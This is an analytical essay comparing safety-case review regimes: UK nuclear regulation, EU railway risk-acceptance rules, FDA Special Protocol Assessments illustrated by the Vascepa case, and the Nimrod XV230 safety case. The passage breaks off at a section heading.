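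Fingleton reports that in the 2006 edition the inspectorate lowered several dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, while acknowledging that the estimates of risk had hardly changed. Licensees therefore faced stricter targets because they had performed well, with no new view of what the public would tolerate. This is a hazard of letting the reviewer revise the criteria on its own.

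Defenders of the targets reply that they bind nobody and only tell inspectors when to stop asking. Fingleton answers that ONR also described them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that names like "target" and "objective" led both sides to treat them as requirements. He has a point about the names, but under ONR's policy a licensee that reached the objective in the 2014 principles still had to do more if more was reasonably practicable.

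Finally, Fingleton criticises the rule on gross disproportion, which made the invented company buy its cooling system. He finds the case law inconsistent. Some judges required gross disproportion, while Lord Mance in the Supreme Court called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark is binding. Fingleton notes that other countries do not use the concept, and he wants the law to require only proportionate measures.

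He recommends that the government, rather than ONR, define tolerable risk for nuclear power, since this depends on how society values its benefits as well as its dangers. That would leave the decision to a government committed to building reactors. He would also have ministers direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. Companies could then rely on what is now a stopping rule for inspectors.

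### The government's response and the regulator's reply

In March 2026, the UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). In its statement to Parliament, it promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret tolerable risk. It may do less than the taskforce wanted on gross disproportion. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the phrase that Fingleton wanted to replace. It also reports plans to let ONR weigh economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) asks how much such changes might reduce regulatory independence.

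In its reply to the taskforce, ONR (2025) agreed that licensees seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. It said it was looking for ways to give licensees confidence that a challenge would not bring delay or other harm. In June 2026 it reissued its guidance on safety cases. A deputy director said in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that the aim was to make safety cases a practical tool again for the people who run the plant.

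In the consultation draft, ONR writes that the focus levels are not targets for licensees and that inspectors should not seek additional improvements once a plant meets them. It has also raised the level for a neighbour's normal dose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, citing likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately people can measure them. On the linear model, 0.1 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of five in a million a year, five times the one in a million that HSE gave as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk. ONR still uses the focus level to mark that boundary, so in normal operation either the linear model or the one-in-a-million figure no longer determines the boundary.

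The expert panel was due to report by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for the findings when it opened its consultation on 27 July. ONR plans to update the risk framework again once it has them, so the numbers in the new edition may soon change.

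## The legal list of acceptable arguments for European railways

European railway law gives companies less choice than ONR gives nuclear licensees, who can build a safety case in their own way if the result is equally safe. The law names three types of argument that can show a risk is acceptable, and a company making an important change to a railway must use at least one of them for every hazard that is more than negligible.

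European railway companies could once operate if they complied with their own country's rules and standards, according to *Report on the Return of Experience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), the EU rail agency's evaluation of the newer approach. The EU wanted companies to think in terms of risk, and it wanted trains and signalling systems accepted in one country to enter service more easily in another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common safety method for these purposes. It replaced a 2009 version and was amended in 2015.

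### Who argues and who checks

The proponent, which the Regulation calls the proposer, may be a train operator, a manager of tracks and signals, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. It must first decide whether its change is significant. Unless national rules settle the question, it uses expert judgement and six criteria: the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty of the change, its complexity, how well the proponent can monitor it, whether the proponent can undo it, and the combined effect of earlier changes that the proponent judged not significant. If the proponent decides that the change is not significant, it only has to keep a record of its reasons.

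For a significant change, the reviewer's role is split. An independent assessor examines whether the proponent has applied the method properly and whether the results are suitable. The assessor needs official accreditation or recognition, but the proponent usually appoints it and may use a sufficiently independent unit of its own organisation. The assessor writes a report but has no veto. The proponent decides how to respond, documents any disagreement, and declares that all the hazards it has identified are under control.

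If the change also needs official authorisation, the national safety authority must accept this declaration and may demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The proponent must therefore first show that the system is safe, but after the declaration the burden of proof shifts to the authority.

### Defining the system

Suppose that a company wants to replace the relays (electromechanical switches) that control the signals on a commuter line with computers. Before it looks for hazards, it has to write a system definition covering seven things:

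- the purpose of the system;
- its functions and elements, including the people who work with it;
- its boundary;
- its interfaces with other systems, such as the trains' brakes;
- its environment, including heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference;
- the existing safety measures;
- the assumptions that limit the risk assessment.

These items cover the operating context and many of the factual assumptions. The law requires the proponent to appoint the assessor "at the earliest appropriate stage", but it does not require them to agree on the definition before the analysis begins.

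The definition can also change, because the proponent adds new safety requirements to it as they emerge from the analysis. The British Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) advises that a preliminary definition should be enough to decide whether a change is significant, but that the proponent may have to revise this decision as the design develops.

The definition leaves out one starting point, which is that the railway is safe as it stands. The method presupposes this because it applies to changes, as van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough*. If the company keeps its relays, it never has to defend them by this method.

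### Three routes to an acceptable risk

The proponent identifies and records the reasonably foreseeable hazards. It may set aside those whose risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable, as long as it justifies doing so and their combined risk does not exceed a defined share of the overall risk. It must address the rest by one or more of three routes.

A **code of practice** is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people follow it correctly. The signalling company could use a recognised standard on electrical earthing to control the risk of a technician getting a shock. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry, or the proponent must justify it to the assessor's satisfaction. It must also be relevant to this hazard in this system and available to assessors on request. If the company departs from the code, it must show that its alternative is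 at least as safe.

The EU's technical specifications for interoperability, which help trains to cross borders, can serve as codes of practice where relevant. But Castellani (2017) warned in *Training in Budapest Technical University on CSM-RA*, a course by the French railway company SNCF, that complying with them alone does not fully cover safety, because they deal with safety only as far as interoperability requires.

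A **reference system** is an existing system that the proponent compares with its own. The proponent might argue that drivers will see its new signals well enough because drivers on a neighbouring line already use the same ones. The neighbouring line must have similar functions and interfaces and be used in similar operating and environmental conditions. Its signals must also have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. If trains run at 80 km/h on the neighbouring line and 140 km/h on this one, the proponent has to show separately that the extra speed leaves drivers no worse off.

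**Explicit risk estimation** is for hazards that neither of the other routes covers, such as a software fault that turns a signal green when there is a train on the track ahead. The proponent estimates how often the accident would happen and how bad it would be, in numbers or in descriptive categories. It then compares the result with a criterion from EU law or from a national rule that the country has formally notified. The method must represent the system in all its modes of operation, and a small change in the input assumptions must not produce very different safety requirements. Depending on the criterion, the proponent may judge hazards individually or together.

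The assessor checks how the proponent has used a route but may not impose one. The European Commission has thus completed one of Krabbe's tasks for the opening stage, choosing the admissible argument types, for every railway in the EU. It has also written down most of the critical questions. For an argument from comparison, for example, the conditions for a reference system state how the two cases must be alike.

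If a suitable code or reference system covers a hazard, the law also requires both sides to treat the risk as acceptable, without having to estimate it or name a tolerable level. Whoever wrote the code or approved the older system has already made the judgement about tolerable risk. The rule saves a great deal of work and leaves the parties little to argue about except whether the code or system fits the case, which they cannot judge without a good system definition.

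### Targets per operating hour

For some technical failures, the law also supplies numbers. The 2015 amendment introduced two harmonised design targets, which apply when the proponent uses explicit risk estimation:

| If the function fails, it could lead directly to | Highest permitted failure rate | For one function running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic accident, typically affecting many people and killing several | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per operating hour | Once in about 114,000 years |
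| A critical accident, typically affecting very few people and killing at least one | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) per operating hour | Once in about 1,140 years |

"Directly" means that nothing else has to fail for the accident to happen. If an independent barrier, such as an automatic brake, would normally prevent the accident, the company may use a less demanding target if it shows that the barrier makes up the difference. The targets cover electrical, electronic and programmable systems but not purely mechanical ones, and nobody may use them as a limit for a country's whole railway.

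No company could prove the stricter figure by testing alone. Under the 5 per cent rule that the trolley's board considered, a single function would have to run for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A failure rate is also a poor measure of design errors, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The law therefore requires the proponent to control these errors through safety and quality processes from recognised standards, in proportion to the target, so much of the evidence for one in a billion is about how engineers worked rather than how often the equipment failed.

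The European Commission originally called its numbers "risk acceptance criteria". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) changed the name to separate the acceptance of a technical system from the acceptance of operational risk and of the risk of the railway as a whole.

The main reason for the targets was mutual recognition. Once a system has been accepted under the common method, later assessors of the same system may not call its safety report into question. This applies only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the first proponent applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk, but European countries did not have equivalent criteria.

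### One signalling system under two national rules

French practice required a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaced. German practice used minimum endogenous mortality, which Global Railway Review describes in terms of limits on individual risk. This rule takes the lowest natural death rate of any age group and allows a technical system to add only a small fraction of that rate. British practice required risk to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, the same duty that applies to reactors.

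Suppose the company proposes its signalling computers for identical lines in France and Germany. The system performs 570 functions whose failure could lead directly to a collision. Each just meets the target of one failure in a billion hours, so one of the 570 fails about once in 200 years. The relays the computers would replace fail about once in 500 years, but the computers cost much less to maintain.

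Suppose every such failure causes a collision between two of the line's 200 daily trains, and each collision kills one in twenty of the people aboard. In any given collision, a commuter who rides two trains a day has a 1 in 50 chance of being aboard, and so a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Her yearly risk is 2 in a million with the relays and 5 in a million with the computers.

In this example, the lowest natural death rate is 200 in a million a year, and the German rule permits an addition of one-twentieth of that, or 10 in a million. The table also includes a second, run-down line, where the old equipment is much more dangerous.

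| Yearly risk of death for a daily commuter | Commuter line | Run-down line |
|---|---|---|
| Old signalling | 2 in a million | 30 in a million |
| New signalling | 5 in a million | 20 in a million |
| French rule: no more than the old system | Fails | Passes |
| German rule: no more than 10 in a million | Passes | Fails |

Both countries have the same failure rates, collision model and estimate of the commuter's risk. If another year of tests refined the company's estimate for the commuter line from 5 to 4 in a million, neither verdict would change. The verdicts would agree only if the estimate fell to 2 or rose above 10, and the tests might not move it that far. The company and the French authority could argue indefinitely about software quality when their disagreement is about whether passengers may lose some of the safety they already have.

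Each rule has an awkward consequence. Under the French rule, passengers on the run-down line can be exposed to four times the risk that disqualifies new signals on the neighbouring line, because their old equipment was bad. Each improvement also becomes the baseline for the next system, much as ONR's predecessor once lowered its dose targets because the industry had done well. The German rule sets the same limit for everyone, but a very safe railway may become five times more dangerous without exceeding it. In Britain, the company would have to work out what it would cost to bring the risk from 5 back down to 2, and the answer might differ from line to line.

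The common method allows these criteria without choosing between them. The French comparison resembles the reference-system route, except that under that route old relays qualify as a reference only if they could still be approved today. The German limit and a cost test can both be used as notified national rules under explicit risk estimation.

The design targets do not settle the dispute over the commuter line either, although the new system meets them. They are the strictest targets a country can require for mutual recognition, unless it uses a notified national rule to ask for more to maintain its existing level of safety. If relays of this quality were typical in France, such a rule could set the limit at 0.4 failures in a billion hours instead of one. The recitals of an EU measure on safety targets, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also include the aim of not reducing current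 safety performance in any member state. This aim is close to the French rule, but applied to whole countries.

*Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022), an overview by the engineering consultancy Hatch, reports general agreement that railways' risk criteria should come from a political process and reflect society's values. This is sensible advice for the invented dispute, since the engineers have already done their part, but a political decision in each country could well reproduce the same two rules.

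### How companies use the method

Before the Commission adopted its new targets, the consultancy EBP tested them on one Swiss and one German railway case. EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems* described the use of explicit criteria on European railways as "still vague". Jovicic's evaluation, which the agency completed in December 2018, suggests that companies seldom use explicit risk estimation, except for signalling and innovative technology, because they think it needs the most expertise and costs the most. When they do use it, they seem to rely mainly on expert judgement rather than numbers.

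Companies prefer codes of practice, and the slides *CSM RA Summary of essentials* (2020) note that the method's application guides also favour standards and reference systems. But Jovicic found that companies often apply a well-known standard without checking that it is relevant to the hazard. When they compare their system with an existing one, they often forget to check that the existing one has proved acceptably safe and would still qualify for approval. In the invented case, the company would make this mistake if it cited its neighbour's signals without finding out whether anyone would approve them today.

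The system definitions are also usually incomplete. Boundaries and interfaces are unclear, and the environmental limits and the assumptions behind the assessment are often missing. Some proponents leave out whole parts of the system without justification. An assessor then cannot tell whether the hazard list is complete or whether a code fits the case.

Companies often appoint assessors too late to correct this, when the design is already fixed. In some countries unfamiliar with risk-based thinking, companies often ignore an assessor's conclusions and don't document the disagreement, although the law requires them to. Some large companies narrow the assessor's scope by contract, ask the assessor not to make the limits clear in the report, and then hope other countries will recognise the report for a much wider scope.

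Companies class only 2 to 5 per cent of changes as significant, so most changes never reach an assessor. According to Jovicic, companies misuse the distinction to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor. Different people in the same company can also reach different decisions about the same change. Some respondents wanted the law to treat every safety-relevant change as significant by default, or to list changes that always are. A complete list of acceptable arguments has little effect if one party can decide that no argument is necessary.

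The evidence has limits. The agency asked 115 safety authorities, certifiers and assessors about their experience, and 38 replied. Only 12 of the 28 national safety authorities replied, although the law obliges them to help. The agency did not survey the companies directly, and assessors have an interest in saying that companies should hire them earlier and more often. However, some authorities and assessors thought the draft was too favourable to the big companies, and authorities that had not replied did not dispute the draft.

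Jovicic nevertheless concluded that the method was effective and did not recommend revising it. He based this on the companies that understood it and applied it correctly, which he estimated at no more than 10 to 15 per cent of operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies. He attributed the failures elsewhere to inexperience and a shortage of experts. This standard is generous, because if most users cannot apply a method after several years, the method may be part of the problem. His evidence does suggest that companies with enough trained staff can use the three routes.

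In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) reported for the same agency that the sector "still struggles" after twenty years of EU legislation meant to move it from a rule-based to a risk-based approach. They proposed clarifying points of interpretation but leaving the risk assessment process, including the three routes, unchanged. They also raised the possibility of extending the method from changes to everyday operation. Companies would then have to justify the safety of the parts of the railway they have not changed, which the method has so far presumed to be safe.

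## Written agreements on evidence before American drug trials

European railway law lists the acceptable types of argument for every company. In the United States, a drug company can get a narrower agreement for its own trial. Through a Special Protocol Assessment, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, can agree in writing before the trial starts that its design is good enough to support approval. A protocol is the written plan of a trial. The company is the proponent, and the FDA is the reviewer.

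A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, usually by comparing patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. The endpoint is the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Suppose a company tests a useless drug, records ten unrelated endpoints, and counts as a success any difference that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the company has to name a single endpoint before the trial, the probability is 5 per cent.

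Naming the endpoint early protects FDA from being misled. The written agreement is meant to remove the company's risk of spending years on a trial and then learning that FDA thinks it measured the wrong thing.

### How a company gets an agreement

Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1997. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company normally meets the agency first to discuss how the trial fits into the drug's development. It then submits the full protocol, including the statistical plan, with supporting evidence and specific questions. It must justify its choice of patients, dose, comparison group and endpoint, and explain how it will handle missing data and limit the overall chance of a false positive. It must submit the request before the trial begins.

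FDA aims to answer 90 per cent of requests within 45 days, but takes longer if it needs outside experts. It sends either an agreement or a letter explaining its objections. A company that receives objections can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway, in which case FDA will review the results.

An agreement means that FDA accepts the critical elements of the design, such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. It does not mean that FDA has approved every detail, that one trial will be enough, or that the results will justify approval, even if the company follows the protocol exactly. In terms of the five kinds of starting point, the parties have settled what counts as evidence, but not how much harm from side effects would be tolerable given the benefit. FDA decides that later, based on the whole application.

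### The lawful grounds for withdrawal

Under the U.S. Code (2020), an agreement can change after testing begins only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that someone has since identified a "substantial scientific issue" that matters for judging whether the drug is safe or works.

FDA gives four examples of such an issue:

- data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients;
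- safety concerns about the drug or others of its class;
- a fundamental change in how doctors diagnose or manage the disease;
- false statements or omissions in the company's original request that undermine the design.

The law requires the issue to have been identified after testing began, but it does not require new facts. FDA also counts a re-evaluation of existing knowledge, so a fact that everyone overlooked at the start can be enough. In its commitments to the industry, which pays fees towards drug reviews, FDA reads the grounds more narrowly and promises not to change its view unless public health concerns emerge that it had not recognised at the time.

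The division director must notify the company in writing, explain the reasons and offer a meeting before deciding whether to withdraw the agreement. After a withdrawal, the company may have another meeting and then appeal to higher levels of the agency. The company should follow the scientific literature and tell FDA about any finding that might affect the agreement. If it changes the protocol substantially without FDA's consent, FDA is no longer bound by the agreement.

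FDA rarely withdraws these agreements. It counts more than 1,000 for drugs from 1997 to 2016 and says it withdrew less than 1 per cent of them. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015) gives ten withdrawals among about 1,000 agreements, but over only seven years. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though both put the rate at about 1 per cent or lower. The risk is probably higher for a company whose trial succeeds, because many trials fail anyway, leaving FDA no reason to withdraw the agreement.

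These figures also do not show how often trials with agreements lead to approval. Even a comparison of approval rates would be hard to interpret, because companies choose which protocols to submit and FDA agrees only to designs it considers sound. Drugs with agreements might have been approved more often than others even without them.

### A blood-fat level as a substitute for heart disease

Vascepa is a purified omega-3 fatty acid that the company Amarin makes from fish oil. It lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2012 FDA approved it for people with triglycerides above 500 milligrams per decilitre, mainly because levels that high can inflame the pancreas.

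Amarin also wanted approval for people with triglyceride levels between 200 and 499 who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. This was a far bigger market, which NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) put at a fifth of the US population. Lowering triglycerides in these patients is meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

Testing that directly takes thousands of patients and several years. Amarin instead proposed to measure triglycerides as a surrogate endpoint, one that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. FDA agreed in July 2009, and the resulting trial was called ANCHOR. The argument for approval had two premises:

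1. Vascepa lowers triglycerides in people who already take statins.
2. Lowering triglycerides with a drug in such people reduces their risk of heart disease.

ANCHOR could test only the first. FDA and Amarin assumed the second, which was reasonable at the time. In 2008 FDA had approved a rival drug, Trilipix, for use with statins because of its effects on blood fats.

Before Amarin could apply for approval on the basis of ANCHOR, FDA required it to start a much larger trial, REDUCE-IT, and enrol at least half the planned patients. REDUCE-IT would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Amarin and FDA signed a separate agreement on its design in August 2011. Amarin later claimed that FDA's requirement cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months.

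ANCHOR enrolled 702 patients for 12 weeks. In 2011 Amarin announced that the trial had succeeded, with triglycerides 21.5 per cent lower in patients who took four grams of Vascepa a day than in those on placebo.

### Three trials of other drugs

While Amarin was working on ANCHOR and its application, other researchers were testing the second premise. They gave patients a statin, added a drug that lowers triglycerides, and counted cardiovascular events. Rosebraugh, who ran the FDA office above the division that reviewed Vascepa, describes three such trials.

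| Trial | Drug added to a statin | Results public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate, closely related to Trilipix | March 2010 | Triglycerides fell, but the reduction in cardiovascular events was not statistically significant |
| AIM-HIGH (3,414 patients) | Extended-release niacin | December 2011 | Stopped early for lack of benefit |
| HPS2-THRIVE (25,673 patients) | Extended-release niacin with a drug to reduce flushing | March 2013 | No benefit |

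FDA did not abandon the premise after the first failure. In May 2011 it asked an advisory committee of outside experts what to do about Trilipix. Six members wanted to keep the drug's approval for use with statins but add the new findings to the label, four wanted to withdraw that approval, and three wanted no change. FDA kept the approval, added the findings to the label, and waited for the other two trials.

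Amarin applied for the wider approval in February 2013, 16 days before the researchers presented the results of HPS2-THRIVE.

### The committee's vote and the withdrawal

On 16 October 2013 FDA asked its advisory committee whether to approve the new use of Vascepa before REDUCE-IT finished, and the committee voted 9 to 2 against. NEJM reports that members were unsure how much Vascepa lowered triglycerides and whether this would help patients' hearts. Some worried that approval would cause confusion if REDUCE-IT then failed.

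The committee's doubts about the size of the effect came from the placebo, which was mineral oil. Levels of LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, rose by 9 per cent in the placebo group, which is unusual for a supposedly inert substance. Compared with such a placebo, a drug that leaves LDL unchanged will appear to lower it by about 8 per cent. The committee decided that the effect on triglycerides was real but hard to measure precisely. The design that FDA accepted depended on an inert placebo, and nobody seems to have examined that assumption closely until the results came in.

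One member asked whether FDA would consider approving cholesterol drugs in stages, as it does with diabetes drugs. According to Pink Sheet's *Cholesterol Drug Approvals May Hinge On Outcomes Studies* (2013), an FDA official showed little willingness, because the drugs are meant to reduce cardiovascular risk and no other measure seemed an adequate substitute.

The FDA withdrew the ANCHOR agreement on 29 October. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to establish that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients. Amarin's shares fell 15 per cent in early after-hours trading.

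Amarin asked the division to reinstate the agreement. Amarin (2013) argued that FDA had put the wrong question to the committee, and that the committee would have supported approval if asked to vote on the use that the agreement covered. A group made up mostly of Amarin investors also petitioned the head of the agency (BioCentury, *Group petitions FDA to overturn rescission of ANCHOR SPA*, 2013). In December FDA told Amarin that it now regarded the appeal and the drug application as separate decisions (Amarin, *Form 8-K*, 2013).

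FDA's Office of New Drugs, which includes the division, refused on procedural grounds to review an appeal, according to FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin's Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*. The division itself declined to reinstate the agreement in January 2014 (Amarin, 2014). Two higher levels of FDA then upheld the withdrawal, the last of them in September 2014. They reasoned that no good trial had shown that lowering triglycerides with a drug gives patients on statins a cardiovascular benefit, and that three recent trials had failed to find one. In April 2015 FDA formally refused to approve the new use, but acknowledged that Amarin had run ANCHOR as agreed and met its goals.

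### REDUCE-IT and the second dispute over mineral oil

REDUCE-IT gave 8,179 patients on statins either four grams of Vascepa a day or mineral oil, and followed them for a median of 4.9 years. The investigators reported in November 2018 that 17.2 per cent of the Vascepa group had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, stroke or other event the trial counted, compared with 22.0 per cent of the placebo group. That is one fewer patient with an event for every 21 treated.

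Brennan (2019), in *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin's Vascepa Label*, reports that the committee that had rejected the wider use in 2013 later voted 16 to 0 for approval. Amarin had asked FDA to approve the drug for patients with triglycerides of 135 or more, according to Tarius' *Background Analysis* (2019). In December 2019 FDA approved it only for patients with triglycerides of at least 150 who also had cardiovascular disease, or diabetes and two other risk factors.

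After a year, median LDL had risen by about 10 per cent in the placebo group and 3 per cent in the Vascepa group, a difference of about 5 milligrams per decilitre. Critics again objected to the mineral oil, arguing that it had harmed the patients who took it and made Vascepa look better than it was. In statin trials, lowering LDL by 39 milligrams per decilitre reduces major events by roughly 22 per cent, so a difference of 5 would account for a reduction of about 3 per cent. REDUCE-IT found a reduction of about 25 per cent, so LDL cannot explain most of the result, although markers of inflammation also rose in the placebo group.

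In 2020 the STRENGTH trial tested a different omega-3 drug against corn oil in 13,078 patients and found no benefit. The results of the two trials may differ because of the drugs or because of the placebos, and the trials alone cannot show which.

### Keeping an agreement or following the evidence

Amarin had run the trial as agreed, met the endpoint, and paid to enrol half the patients in a second trial, which was a condition of applying. If a regulator can withdraw after a trial succeeds, the agreement doesn't protect the company when it needs it. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* (2016) notes that the case drew scrutiny largely because the trial was complete and positive. Ellen Seely, a committee member who agreed that there was no evidence of benefit to patients' hearts, still worried that the bar might now be too high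 for small companies. The House Appropriations Committee wanted FDA to justify such changes more fully, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention*.

Amarin also objected that the three trials had tested drugs that work differently from Vascepa. This is a serious point, but it undermines Amarin's own argument. If the effect of lowering triglycerides depends on the drug, then a fall in triglycerides is not good evidence about any particular drug, and ANCHOR's result does not show that Vascepa prevents heart attacks.

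FDA's position was that the endpoint, lower triglycerides, had only ever mattered as a substitute for a benefit patients could feel. The statute requires FDA to judge whether a drug is effective on the evidence available when it decides. Approving Vascepa on a premise FDA no longer believed would have exposed millions of people to a daily drug for an unproven benefit. Companies could also see in the law from the start that a scientific issue could undo an agreement, so Amarin was not relying on an unconditional promise.

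REDUCE-IT's success does not show that FDA was wrong in 2013. Patients in that trial benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides had dropped below 150 after a year, which suggests that Vascepa works largely in some other way. The drug was effective, but the agreed evidence was a poor reason to believe it was. Doctors could prescribe Vascepa for these patients before FDA approved that use, and many did, which reduced the harm from waiting.

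FDA's handling of the timing is harder to defend. It amended the ANCHOR agreement with Amarin in May 2010, two months after ACCORD-Lipid was published, and kept triglycerides as the endpoint. AIM-HIGH had failed more than a year before Amarin applied. FDA can reply that each of these trials left room for doubt and that HPS2-THRIVE was much larger than AIM-HIGH. But it also moved at different speeds for different companies. According to Rosebraugh, the label of Niaspan, a niacin drug, still included use with statins in March 2015, 17 months after Amarin lost its agreement. FDA then removed that use from the labels of Niaspan and Trilipix. Rosebraugh was giving evidence for FDA in Amarin's lawsuit over what the company could tell doctors, so he had reason to present the agency's conduct as consistent.

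In its current guidance, FDA says it should announce the withdrawal of an agreement as early as possible and try to identify others affected by the same issue. FDA Law Blog interprets the 2016 draft of this guidance as an attempt to ease concern caused by the Amarin case.

### What a safety review can borrow

The trolley's makers also used a surrogate, since they tested it on a dummy and the hospital needs it to stop for people. Suppose the board and the manufacturer had agreed in writing, before any tests, that 2,995 stops in front of the dummy without a failure would show that the trolley stops reliably enough. The trolley passes, but meanwhile another hospital discovers that the same sensor detects dummies but often misses patients in dark dressing gowns.

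Under a rule like FDA's, the board could withdraw the agreement, because someone has identified a substantial problem with the evidence since testing began. It would have to explain the problem in writing, meet the manufacturer and allow an appeal. It could not withdraw merely because a new chairman preferred a 1 per cent rule, which would require 4,603 clean stops. This gives the manufacturer the protection it needs against a reviewer who keeps raising the standard, and the board loses nothing it should want to keep. The fixity problem does not arise, because the parties agreed before any tests.

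A safety review could copy this process by setting a deadline for replies, keeping a written record, naming the official who decides and allowing the agreement to be reopened only on a short list of grounds. It could also require the proponent to report bad news about the agreed evidence, as the drug company must, because the proponent usually hears it first.

The procedure works less well for the rest of a safety case. A trial tests a hypothesis that the company fixed beforehand, with a pass mark that the results either meet or miss. Many claims in a safety case, such as the completeness of the hazard list, have no such test. In a drug application, FDA agrees on the trial in advance and reviews the rest of the application later, including side effects that nobody predicted.

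A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, while engineers often change a system in response to test results. If the manufacturer replaced the trolley's sensor after 2,000 runs, a strict agreement would lapse and the count would start again. That may be right for a new sensor but excessive for a new wheel, so the parties would have to agree beforehand which changes would restart the count.

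Withdrawing an agreement can also have worse consequences in a safety review. When FDA withdrew the ANCHOR agreement, Vascepa stayed on the market for its approved use, and the REDUCE-IT trial was already collecting the missing evidence. A hospital that depends on its trolleys, or a grid that depends on a reactor, may have no such trial under way. The parties would then need a rule for the period until the evidence is available, like the one ONR applies to old plants that exceed the basic safety level.

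## The Nimrod safety case that assumed the aircraft was safe

The organisations that produced a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod assumed that the aircraft was already safe, and none of them raised that assumption for discussion. They finished the safety case in March 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

### The fire

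The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime reconnaissance version of the Comet airliner. XV230, the aircraft that exploded, had been the first of the type to enter RAF service, in October 1969. It was on a routine mission over Helmand Province and had just refuelled from a tanker. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a fire warning followed soon afterwards, and the crew sent a mayday call. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

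Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Working from photographs and recovered recording equipment, a military Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had probably collected in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, where a hot-air pipe ignited it. The Defence Secretary then appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, including the safety case. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. A training company has republished its executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

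Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the pipe's role, but was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the next most likely source was a leaking coupling. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel may never be determined, but an overflow or a leak would have put it next to the same pipe, and the safety case was supposed to identify this kind of hazard.

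### "Safe anyway"

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and drawing up the safety case then became a paperwork exercise.

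In the trolley's diagram, this would amount to moving the top goal into the assumptions, where it needs no support. Every document filed under it then looks like confirmation. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the safety case authors searched for old design data that would demonstrate safety and did not look for gaps. Haddon-Cave compared this work to archaeology. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage the same habit, because the author starts from the claim that the system is safe and may work backwards.

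Thirty years of flying is still evidence, and the Nimrod safety case could have argued from it openly. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. Under the 5 per cent rule from the trolley example, its owner can claim a rate below about 1 in 100,000 hours. But if only 9,000 of those hours were on flights that refuelled in the air, the owner can claim no better than 1 in 3,000 hours for such flights. The argument also needs an honest count of near misses, and the Nimrod had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that nobody took as a warning.

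The Nimrod safety case would have faced another difficulty under European railway law, which accepts a reference system only if it would still qualify for approval. Someone would have had to ask whether a hot pipe beside possible fuel leaks, in a bay without fire suppression, would be approved in 2004.

The manufacturer, the customer and the adviser all believed the aircraft was safe before the work started. A critical discussion begins with a difference of opinion, and they had none, so nobody had to defend the assumption.

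### Thirty years of changes

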